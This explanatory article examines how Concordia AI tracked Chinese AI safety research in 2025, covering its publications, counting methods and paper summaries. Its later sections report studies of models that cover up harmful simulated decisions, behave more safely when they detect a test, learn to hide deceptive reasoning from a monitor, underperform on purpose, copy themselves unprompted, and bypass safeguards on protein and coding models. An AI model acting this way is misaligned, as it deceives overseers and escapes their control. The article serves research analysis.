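# How Concordia AI Tracked AI Safety Research in China in 2025

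## What is Concordia AI, and what did it publish about AI safety in China?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based organisation that works on preventing serious harm from increasingly capable AI systems (AI safety) and on the rules that governments and companies set for them (AI governance). In 2025 it ran four publications that readers outside China use to follow the subject. Three of them describe what Chinese researchers, companies and officials do: an English-language newsletter called *AI Safety in China*, a public database of research papers, and a report called *State of AI Safety in China (2025)*. The fourth, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, tests AI models from developers around the world, including American developers, and scores them on how dangerous they are and how safely they behave. The platform does not measure research output, so a change in its scores is not evidence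 that Chinese laboratories are doing more or less safety research.

### The organisation

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to his contributor biography for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, *Brian Tse*, 2025). An older profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he is an affiliate, gives his company's earlier name, Concordia Consulting, and credits him with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's statement of its principles (GovAI, *Brian Tse*). Concordia AI now has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to its event page *AI Governance in Singapore*. Kwan Yee Ng heads its international work. She was also one of the writers of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which has the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations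 and the European Union (Oxford AIGI, *Kwan Yee Ng*).

Besides publishing, Concordia AI advises on policy in China, helps build up technical safety research there, and promotes cooperation between China and other countries. In June 2023 it co-hosted a day of talks in Beijing with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation went to San Francisco in October 2026 to brief OpenAI's staff.

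The fullest account of Concordia AI's funding is in its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the predecessor of the 2025 report. Concordia AI describes itself there as a certified social enterprise that is independent and receives no funding from any government or political group. It says it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and that this work was unrelated to the 2024 report. It does not name the companies, give the sums or explain where the rest of its income comes from, so readers cannot tell whether any of the AI developers in the report were also clients.

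### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Concordia AI broadened the term slightly in its 2024 report to include narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It mostly tracks two kinds of harm. Misuse is when a person uses a model for a harmful purpose, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, regardless of what anyone intended.

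Researchers look for signs of both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for scoring and comparing models. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so its developer cannot withdraw it and users can remove its safeguards.

### The four publications

Concordia AI started its newsletter in 2023. In *AI Safety in China #1*, it promised to follow China's role in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models", and to publish about every two weeks. Each issue sorts its news into international governance, domestic governance and technical research, and most items end with a paragraph headed "Implications", in which Concordia AI interprets the news. The schedule soon slipped. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out in April 2025 and covered three months. Concordia AI attributed the delay to its work on the AI summit in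 France and other research, and hoped to return to a monthly schedule. By 29 October 2026 it had reached number 31, having published twelve more numbered issues in nineteen months, with special editions in between. The last four came two to three weeks apart, according to the index page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter had just over 700 subscribers in May 2024, from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the press, and later had more than 1,000.

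The database is a running list for researchers who study China and AI safety, with no issues or publication dates. Concordia AI attached it to its 2024 report as an appendix, and the earliest papers listed date from April 2023. Each paper must deal with the safety of frontier models and have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. A second tab lists the research groups that produce the most such work. The database also includes Chinese safety evaluations, and it had more than 40 by the time Concordia AI reviewed 2024 in *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI uses the database whenever it writes about how much safety research China produces.

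The 2025 report, published that July, covers May 2024 to June 2025 and is the third in a series. The first, from October 2023, ran to about 160 pages and aimed to close a gap in foreign knowledge of Chinese thinking on AI safety, according to its executive summary, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023). The second, a deck of 107 slides from May 2024, covered technical research, international and domestic governance, industry practice, and the views of experts and the public. A fourth followed in July 2026 with an interactive website. The intended readers are foreign policymakers and policy advisers. After the first edition, Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind.

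Concordia AI launched the monitoring platform in November 2025, together with a first report covering the third quarter of that year. The launch post, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, explains that developers assess their own models in different ways and without outside checks, while independent testing is too infrequent to show trends clearly. Concordia AI wanted to run the same tests repeatedly on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform is meant for policymakers, researchers and AI developers. Concordia AI published a report for the first quarter of 2026 that May and released a second version of the platform in July.

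### One word for safety and security

Chinese "safety" work is hard to count because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which English-speaking specialists treat as separate. Concordia AI explained in 2024 that AI safety means protecting against broad harm from AI systems, through accident or misuse, while AI security means protecting the systems themselves against attack. A Chinese official who speaks of *rengong zhineng anquan*, "AI anquan", may mean either or both.

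The word "safety" has a third sense, which matters most politically. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. They also require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu AI's models named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a widely noticed safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to these standards. Colville concludes that Western readers who take the pledge as proof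 of shared concerns are reading their own meaning into "safety".

That conclusion probably goes too far if it means there are no shared concerns. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned of the same "linguistic pitfalls" and still found growing evidence of a shift among Chinese scientists and officials. One of their examples is a 2021 paper in which Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, and his co-authors discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to control it. Translation can't explain away a paper like that, but the word *anquan* in a title or policy document doesn't show which kind is meant, so readers have to check the rest of the text.

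Concordia AI's 2024 report on AI safety leaves out data security, the protection of model weights against theft, the physical security of laboratories, and autonomous weapons. It covers the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons, and the robustness of models against attack. Where a Chinese term could mean either "safe" or "secure", Concordia AI gives both meanings. For example, *AI Safety in China #20* quotes an official essay calling for technologies that are "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Some cases are a matter of judgement. Concordia AI's notable safety papers of 2024 included FLAMES, a benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. A stricter reader might have excluded it because it tests models for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness.

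### How independent is the reporting?

Concordia AI takes part in the field it reports on. It hosts a safety forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai that Premier Li Qiang opened in 2025 (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). Tse advises the conference on AI governance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* mentions Concordia AI's partnership with Shanghai AI Lab, with which it wrote a risk management framework. Concordia AI's newsletter also covers the lab's papers.

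Concordia AI also has a post in China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. In 2024 it was deputy chief expert of the alliance's safety governance committee. In the report announcing that appointment, Concordia AI called the committee the alliance's most active body on frontier safety, but said the committee's benchmark dealt more with content and data security than with frontier safety.

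On 13 August 2025, two weeks after WAIC, TIME published an advocacy article by Concordia AI's chief executive. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025) argued against the idea that America can neglect safety because China does. Its evidence included a Politburo study session at which President Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, the place of AI safety in the national emergency plan, the removal of over 3,500 non-compliant AI products, and a doubling of frontier safety papers in a year. Tse linked to Concordia AI's own 2025 report to support the claims that safety has become a political priority and that new national standards are multiplying. Concordia AI exists to promote cooperation, so it has a reason to want its research to reach encouraging conclusions.

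One example of this colouring in the article is Tse's claim that regulators show seriousness by requiring safety assessments before a generative AI product goes public. In its newsletter's review of 2024, Concordia AI had written that those assessments test for "content, discrimination, and other domestic Chinese concerns". Both statements are true, but an American reader of TIME will think of bioweapons and runaway systems, and the assessments were mostly about something else. The newsletter's phrase is also rather mild for the practices that Colville described. Leaving political content out of a report on frontier risks is a defensible choice of scope, but it also lets a Beijing organisation avoid its most delicate subject.

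But Concordia AI also published much that a publicist for Chinese AI would have left out. Its 2024 report said that China's top leaders showed "little focus on safety" in their main policy statement and laboratory visits that spring, that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model mentioned no test against any safety benchmark, and that companies' internal ethics work was "largely a black box". When Ant Group, a large financial technology company, claimed that nearly a fifth of its large-model staff worked on ethics, Concordia AI called the figure difficult to verify. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, and that most of the coding models the think tank had tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. When the monitoring platform opened, Concordia AI singled out the American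 GPT and Claude families for consistently low risk.

There is little sign that Concordia AI suppresses bad news about Chinese companies, some of which may be its clients. Bias is more likely in which developments the newsletter covers and how hopeful the "Implications" paragraph is. Its statements about what a paper tested or what a company disclosed deserve more trust than its statements about where Chinese political will is heading. Its reliability matters beyond its own readers because others cite its figures. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review used Concordia AI's latest paper count as evidence that Beijing's approach to AI safety was changing. Anyone can at least check that count by going through the database, removing the papers that don't seem to belong, and adding up the rest.

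## What did the database and the 2025 report count, and what did they find?

Concordia AI explained its rules for which safety papers to count in the May 2024 report. The figures in the later editions are hard to judge without those rules.

### How a paper enters the database

Suppose a team at a Chinese university tests whether a large language model will help a user make a nerve agent. To be counted, the team's paper must date from April 2023 or later. The 2024 report used papers up to May 2024. The team's paper can be a preprint, which researchers post online before any journal or conference has reviewed it.

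Concordia AI put no number on the "substantial" contribution that Chinese authors must make, and referred readers to a guide in the database itself.

Concordia AI also required the tested model to be a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. It would have left this paper out if the team had run the same test on a small language model. It acknowledged that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers, but accepted this in exchange for a clearly defined list that it could be confident in.

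Concordia AI then assigns the paper to a research area. It adapted its six areas from the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit:

- Alignment: controlling what AI systems tend to do, and making their actions benefit society.
- Robustness: keeping a model's behaviour steady under outside interference, such as prompts written to break its safeguards.
- Systemic safety: wider risks that involve AI, including cyberattacks and the misuse of science, along with deepfake detection and watermarking.
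- Monitoring (evaluations): detecting dangerous abilities as they emerge.
- Monitoring (interpretability): explaining what happens inside a model.
- Monitoring (other): remaining work, for example on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model.

The nerve agent paper could go under evaluations or under systemic safety. In the 2024 report, Concordia AI put a general benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harm under evaluations, and a benchmark for the misuse of chemistry under systemic safety. The counts by research area therefore depend more on judgement than the total does.

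Concordia AI draws its list of "key research groups" from the same papers. It treats the last two or three people named on each paper as "anchor authors" because they probably guided the research. A group qualifies if at least one member was an anchor author on three or more papers in the database. Members' papers aren't added together, so a laboratory where six professors have each guided two papers doesn't make the list.

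### The figures from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 report, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from an average of 6 a month in the seven months before that. Those rates imply a total of about 130 papers. Alignment was the largest area and interpretability was scarce. Concordia AI said this scarcity was partly because much interpretability research uses models too small to meet the database's inclusion rule.

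Concordia AI counted 11 key groups, down from 13 in October 2023, because it had made its requirements stricter. It removed five groups that had published too little relevant work, merged two at Tsinghua University that worked under the same professor, and added four. Most of the 11 were at universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai.

If the doubling in a year that Tse reported in TIME started from the 2024 report's rate, it would mean about 30 papers a month by 2025. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a consistent figure of around 36 papers for June 2025, but that count covers a single month and comes from the 2026 edition of the report. Concordia AI's newsletter announcing the 2025 report gave the period but no counts, so the monthly average, split by research area, and ranking of institutions for 2025 remain unconfirmed.

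In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, Tse said that the report documented around 31 groups that had "published a few papers on AI safety". The top five cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. "A few papers" sounds like the three-paper test of 2024, but it's unclear whether Concordia AI had changed the test. If it hadn't, part of the rise from 11 groups to around 31 came from a general increase in publishing, which brings more groups up to three papers.

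The 2025 report also drew on opinion surveys, whose samples Tse described as limited. In one survey, about 80% of respondents, who were mostly or all students, agreed that AI would do more good than harm. In another, members of the public thought artificial general intelligence could threaten human existence but still wanted it developed, because they believed people could largely control the risks.

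Concordia AI released the next edition on 14 July 2026. It counted 57 papers for April 2026, nearly 60% more than in June 2025, as EconoTimes reported. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Researchers tend to post preprints around conference deadlines, so the difference between June and April may not reflect a trend. The number of key groups also fell slightly while the number of papers rose. Research may have become more concentrated, or Concordia AI may have made its criteria for key groups stricter again, as it did in 2024.

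### Growth in papers and safety's share of research

The rise from 6 papers a month to 57 is too large for bunching or small changes in the rules to explain. Chinese researchers are clearly writing much more about frontier safety than in 2023. It is harder to tell whether they give it a higher priority, because the whole field is growing too.

The number of safety papers can double without their share of all papers growing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese researchers publish 1,000 papers on frontier models in a month, 20 of them about safety, and a year later publish 2,000 in a month, 40 of them about safety. Safety papers have doubled but still make up 2% of the total. For their share to double too, 80 of the 2,000 papers would have to be about safety. If the total had instead tripled to 3,000 while safety papers only doubled, their share would have fallen to about 1.3%.

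Tse's doubling doesn't show whether safety papers make up a rising, steady or falling share of Chinese papers on frontier models. Concordia AI enters only safety papers in the database, so it can't supply the total needed to calculate that share. China now produces more AI research than the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom combined, according to a report by Daniel Hook, the chief executive of the research data company Digital Science, covered in Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*. But Hook's report looks at AI research as a whole, and Chinese papers on frontier models have probably multiplied faster than that since ChatGPT appeared.

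Concordia AI's count of conference sessions comes closer to measuring a share. Concordia AI found 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024. The 2025 conference had more than 100 smaller forums, and Concordia AI concluded that the subject's presence had stayed roughly the same. The paper count changed much more over about the same period. The forum count is crude because it combines safety with governance and gives a small side event the same weight as a large one. It also hardly reflects the organisers' decision to give safety one of the conference's main sessions for the first time in 2025.

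### Whose papers, and how good?

Some of this research is only loosely Chinese. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was one of the key groups in 2024, but Concordia AI left it off its map of the groups' locations because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. Microsoft Research Asia, another key group, belongs to an American company. Concordia AI also highlighted a paper on the risks of AI agents in science by an international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

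Such mixtures are common across AI research. About 60% of AI papers involve more than one institution, and international collaboration between institutions accounts for 29.9%, according to an index covered in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). If an American organisation listed American safety papers by Concordia AI's rule, many papers could appear on both lists. The count is a reasonable measure of how much Chinese researchers take part in frontier safety work, but a poor way to judge which country is ahead.

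The count also gives every paper equal weight, whether it introduces a new method or repeats a known attack on one more model. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to gauge quality by looking at the honours of the groups' leaders. In eight of the 11 key groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a major conference, or was on a Stanford University list of the top 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would be good, but called the measures "incomplete and lagging".

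I would put little weight on them, because a researcher can win an award for work on image recognition and then write a routine safety benchmark.

The papers' reception is better evidence. For instance, the Center for AI Safety listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023.

More papers don't necessarily mean more money or more careers in safety. In a ChinaTalk newsletter essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino describes independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money" and argues that scarce philanthropy and the rules for non-profits favour work inside established institutions. Universities dominate the key groups, which fits his account, but Caixin notes that universities and public institutes are also the backbone of Chinese AI research generally.

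### What companies disclose

Most key groups are at universities, so the paper count is little help in judging what companies do before they release a model. Concordia AI examined the companies separately in its 2025 report and found that only three of 13 Chinese frontier developers had published details of safety assessments.

A later and larger review found a similar pattern. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

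Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted model releases, so the 3.6% figure doesn't mean that disclosure has collapsed since Concordia AI found three companies in 13, or 23%. Concordia AI's figure counts a company as a discloser if it publishes one assessment, even if it releases dozens of other models without one. SemiAnalysis counted an average of about 95 releases per company, which must include many models that were never at the frontier. For someone deciding whether to use a new model, the most useful figure is probably the nine results available by launch day.

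Companies may test privately, as China Economic Review points out, so neither finding shows that they skip testing. But outsiders can't check private tests, and public promises have not supplied the missing information. By July 2025, the safety pledge of December 2024 had 22 signatories, and the accompanying website listed 43 common practices for carrying it out. Concordia AI found these disclosures "relatively generic" and short on detail about individual companies. AI Frontiers reported that no Chinese company that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

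Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a partial exception. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, found that Z.ai shared more about how it assesses risk than it had before. But the reviewers also found that disclosures across the industry neglected important risks and that external testers were not truly independent. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again rated Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

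### Does the database count political control as safety?

Writing for the China Media Project about government standards and company pledges, Colville objected that official Chinese "safety" includes political control. If the same objection applies to the database, some of the growth in safety papers could be growth in censorship research.

Concordia AI's rules deal with this well for much of the list. Papers on chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that seek power cover dangers that safety researchers anywhere would recognise. A study of how to filter political posts with a small model would fail the frontier test. Concordia AI also separated the two subjects in its 2024 analysis, noting that Chinese evaluations were increasingly covering frontier risks "rather than just toxicity, bias, and content security".

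The rules are weaker for alignment, the largest area in 2024. Concordia AI's definition includes making AI's actions benefit society but doesn't say who decides what is beneficial. A technique for making a model obey guidelines works whether they forbid help with nerve agents or criticism of the Party. Unlearning can remove knowledge of how to culture a pathogen or of a protest the government wants people to forget. Techniques from American laboratories can be used in the same ways, so it would make no sense to remove such papers from the list. They are real safety research, but counting them can't establish that the researchers, or the officials who fund them, have the same harms in mind as a foreign reader.

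Evaluations are easier to sort, because you can tell from a benchmark's questions what its makers consider harmful. The database does include mixed cases, such as FLAMES. These may be more common among official bodies. According to Concordia AI, at least three government-backed research institutions had published frontier safety benchmarks or evaluations by the end of 2024. None of the six research areas separates political content from other harms. A sceptical reader could read the test questions and count only the papers on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control. This count would be smaller than Concordia AI's total, but Colville's objection would no longer apply.

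## Which Chinese studies did the newsletter report in 2025, and what did they find?

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, summarises the findings of a few papers in most issues. Between issue 19 in April 2025 and issue 24 at the end of the year, it reported on models that deceive, copy themselves, reproduce toxins and attack computer networks.

### How papers get into an issue

A policy item in the newsletter usually gives the background, then the content of the document or speech, and then an "Implications" paragraph. In issue 23 of AI Safety in China, for instance, Concordia AI reports that China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, lists what the article covers, and then explains that it creates no new binding duties for AI developers. Research papers get a shorter summary, one paragraph on who wrote the paper, what they did and what they found, usually with no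 section on implications. Concordia AI often lists a few more papers by title alone.

The number of papers covered varied by issue. Issue 19, the three-month edition, described seven papers, issue 20 two, and issue 21 four. In issue 23, Concordia AI caught up on papers from June to September, summarizing five and listing eight more by title, and called them "just a subset" of the interesting ones. Issue 24 described one paper. These five issues describe 19 papers and list 17 others. The total of 36 is about as many as Concordia AI counted for June 2025 alone.

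Concordia AI calls the studies it selects "noteworthy" but doesn't say how it chooses them. The selection shows some of the subjects Chinese researchers are working on and where they work, including Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba. It doesn't show how common research on each subject is. Two deception papers in one issue may reflect an increase in such research or an editor's interest in it. Concordia AI also knows some of these researchers well. In issue 24, it reported that Tse and a colleague had contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, which also produced one of the deception studies in issue 21.

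### Deception and dangerous choices

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, put 12 leading language models in charge of decisions in simulated emergencies such as wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulations, designed so that the goals of being helpful, harmless and honest conflicted. Many of the models chose harmful actions without being told to, then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning often behaved worse. The paper appeared that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

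How often models make such choices probably depends on the scenario as well as the model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight newer models on expert-written scenarios. The models nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons, but they threatened to use them far more often. A model's answers often changed from one run to the next, and its behaviour in a crisis often didn't carry over to arms control. The newer models may be more restrained, or the newer scenarios may put them under less pressure. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), another study of simulated nuclear crises, cites a 2024 experiment in which models were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Xu and colleagues showed that models can make catastrophic choices without any malicious instruction, but a simulation is a poor guide to what a model would do in a real command post.

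In issue 20, Concordia AI summarised another study that linked reasoning to risk. Researchers from China and Singapore tested five open models that can reason about images as well as text, and found that attacks on their safeguards were 37.44% more likely to succeed than attacks on their non-reasoning base models. However, in about 16% of the cases where a model's reasoning had become unsafe, its final answer was still safe.

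Another weakness of simulations is that a model may notice it is in one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University noticed this during a routine safety test, when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably facing a test and then behaved more safely. For *Evaluation Faking*, they then gave 17 models harmful requests under eight conditions. The plainest prompt contained no hint of a test, another described a formal evaluation outright, and a third included records of the model's five most recent test questions. A separate model checked the reasoning for mentions of being tested, and its judgements were 95% accurate on a sample of 400.

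Without hints, the models rarely mentioned a test. QwQ-32B did so most often, in 12% of cases on one of the two benchmarks. Hints made some models respond safely much more often. On the same benchmark, Mistral Large, a French model, responded safely to 3% of the harmful requests without a hint, 78% when the prompt announced an evaluation, and 92% when it had records of earlier tests. But with those records, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the test in 92% of cases and responded safely in only 7%, so noticing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The smallest models showed little sign of noticing the tests.

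"Faking" is a strong word for this, because Fan and colleagues' definition doesn't require any intention to mislead. It includes habits a model picked up from its training data, for example from texts about students guessing what an examiner wants. With or without intent, a model's score on a safety benchmark may overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use.

In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried to reduce deception as well as measure it. They trained models to write their reasoning, then a comment on whether that reasoning is deceptive or harmful, and then an answer that takes the comment into account. To make the training examples, they collected reasoning from an existing model, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the comments, and had people correct the results.

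The researchers tested the method on their own benchmark of 180 scenarios, which cover flattering the user, breaking rules to reach a goal, evading honest answers, behaving well only under supervision, and underperforming on purpose. They first asked the model a neutral question to learn its position without pressure, then gave it a goal that favoured a different answer. They counted a case as deceptive if the model's reasoning still agreed with its original position but its final answer didn't. The deception rate was the share of all cases they counted as deceptive.

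In issue 21, AI Safety in China gave the result as a 43.8% reduction in deceptive behaviour and described the method as part of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The figure actually comes from a simpler experiment, in which the researchers trained two small models on worked examples. The deception rates were:

| Model | Prompted to reason | Trained on the same examples without the comments | Trained with the comments |
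|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 24.6% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2% | 26.1% | 15.6% |

Deception falls by 44.9% for Llama and 42.6% for Qwen from the first column of rates to the last, an average of 43.8%. The middle column is the fairer baseline for judging self-monitoring, since those models had the same training except for the comments. Compared with that column, deception falls by about 40% for Qwen but only 16% for Llama. Self-monitoring probably helps, but most of Llama's improvement came from the rest of the training.

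The reinforcement learning experiment used a third model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers rewarded only the model's answers, its reasoning became more deceptive, and the difference between its behaviour before and after its supposed release grew. When a separate model also monitored the reasoning, deceptive reasoning became rarer but the difference in behaviour kept growing, which suggests that Gemma had learned to hide its intentions. With self-monitoring, both stayed lower. The experiment covered only one model and a short training run. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes a model is already aligned enough to diagnose itself accurately, which may not be true of a deceptive model.

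### Copying without instructions

A model that can copy itself to other machines would be harder to shut down. Earlier researchers had mainly tested whether models could do this. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a Shanghai AI Lab study, examines whether agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) copy themselves without being asked.

The researchers built two situations in which copying itself might seem useful to an agent. In one, a sudden rise in demand strains the system the agent is looking after. In the other, the agent loses some of the computing resources it runs on. The researchers tracked whether the agent recognised that something needed doing, formed an intention to replicate, made a copy, and then checked that the copy had served its purpose. According to AI Safety in China, more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

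*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from July, describes a very similar test. The agent works on realistic tasks in a computer cluster managed by Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, and its instructions never mention replication. Replication without being asked is more worrying than replication on request, but also harder to interpret. Engineers use Kubernetes partly to add copies of a program when demand rises, so an agent that copies itself under heavy load may be applying ordinary engineering practice. It is dangerous if the agent makes copies without permission or makes more than the job requires. Even a tendency to do this under heavy load would fall short of an attempt to escape human control.

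### Supervising models and removing what they know

In issue 19, Concordia AI reported that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company, had proposed recursive self-critiquing, a way for people to check the work of AI systems more capable than they are. For example, if a model produces a long proof that a human reviewer can't follow, a second model writes a critique of the proof, and a third criticises that critique. The reviewer then judges one of these later, narrower arguments instead of the proof. In the researchers' experiments, people often found a critique of a critique easier to judge than the original answer, and they judged it more accurately.

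AI models struggled to do the same with their own work. The evidence therefore supports using the method to help human supervisors, but gives little reason to hand supervision over to models. It is also unclear whether a long chain of critiques stays reliable when the first answer is beyond human understanding, because researchers can only score accuracy on questions whose answers they know. In another paper in the same issue, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy found that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model become a better supervisor.

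Several other papers dealt with unlearning, which matters especially for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards. Issue 21 covered two of these studies. In one, researchers from several Chinese institutions protected the parts of a model that hold useful knowledge and trained the rest to become worse at producing unsafe answers. They reported a three- to fourfold improvement in safety, with a loss of only about 0.15% in general usefulness. In the other, however, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University found that many unlearning methods only suppress knowledge, which returns after a little retraining.

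In issue 23, AI Safety in China covered a possible defence from researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities. They alter a model's internal representations in a way they say is irreversible, so that retraining can't recover the removed knowledge. Researchers at South China University of Technology tried a different defence. They trained models to answer dangerous questions with harmless, irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee, so that trying to remove the safeguards damages the model's ability to follow any instructions at all.

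### Dangerous proteins and cyberattacks

Some AI models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to design new proteins. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested whether such models would produce dangerous ones. Their benchmark, SafeProtein, uses 429 toxin and viral proteins with experimentally confirmed properties. AI Safety in China reported that the researchers got past the safeguards in up to 70% of attempts, and that the models often regenerated harmful sequences or structures.

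The 70% is the highest success rate, so it doesn't describe a typical attempt. All 429 proteins were already known, so the test shows how weak the safeguards are, but not that a model can invent a new toxin or that a user could make one in a laboratory. Alongside SafeProtein, Issue 23 covered a defence developed by researchers at Zhejiang University. They used a database of links between harmful and safe proteins to steer models away from the harmful ones, and reported that the models kept their useful abilities.

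PACEbench, from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its makers thought existing tests were too easy and artificial, so they built networks of several machines, with uncertain targets and working defences. Seven leading models managed some of the simple tasks with a single weakness. They did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past defences such as web application firewalls, which filter hostile traffic to websites. Concordia AI reported in issue 24 that the researchers had concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world cyberattacks.

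That conclusion is out of date. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In October, its newsletter reported that Kimi, a Chinese model, was curbing cyber offence. PACEbench's tasks may still be useful for comparing newer models, but the 2025 results are weak evidence of how dangerous those models are.

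### CAICT's test of coding models

Issue 24 also covered less reassuring test results from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry that helps set national AI standards and run safety evaluations. On 24 November 2025, it released a 58-page report on AI safety, along with full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT tested the models for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware.

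CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high, and judged the models to be at medium risk overall. The worst results came from tasks in which a user describes a program in words and the model writes it. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time. They also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse in those tasks.

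These results are compatible with PACEbench's, because a model can give a novice working malicious code and still fail to break into a defended network by itself. CAICT tested the models' safeguards more than the limits of their skill. All 15 models came from Chinese companies, so the ratings can't show whether Chinese coding models are safer than foreign ones. Concordia AI also reported the ratings only as totals, without saying which companies' models CAICT considered high risk.

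CAICT's own comparison of Chinese and foreign testing found that the two use similar methods but focus on different subjects. Foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT helps run the Chinese system, so this is a notable admission, and other evidence supports it. An early preparatory document for China's national standards on generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. AI Safety in China reported in issue 21 that the drafters removed this reference before the public draft and didn't restore it in the final version. Alibaba's account of its safety practices, covered in issue 20, likewise dealt mostly with Chinese regulations and didn't discuss catastrophic risks.

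CAICT's own benchmark has also narrowed. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, noted that in April 2024 the benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

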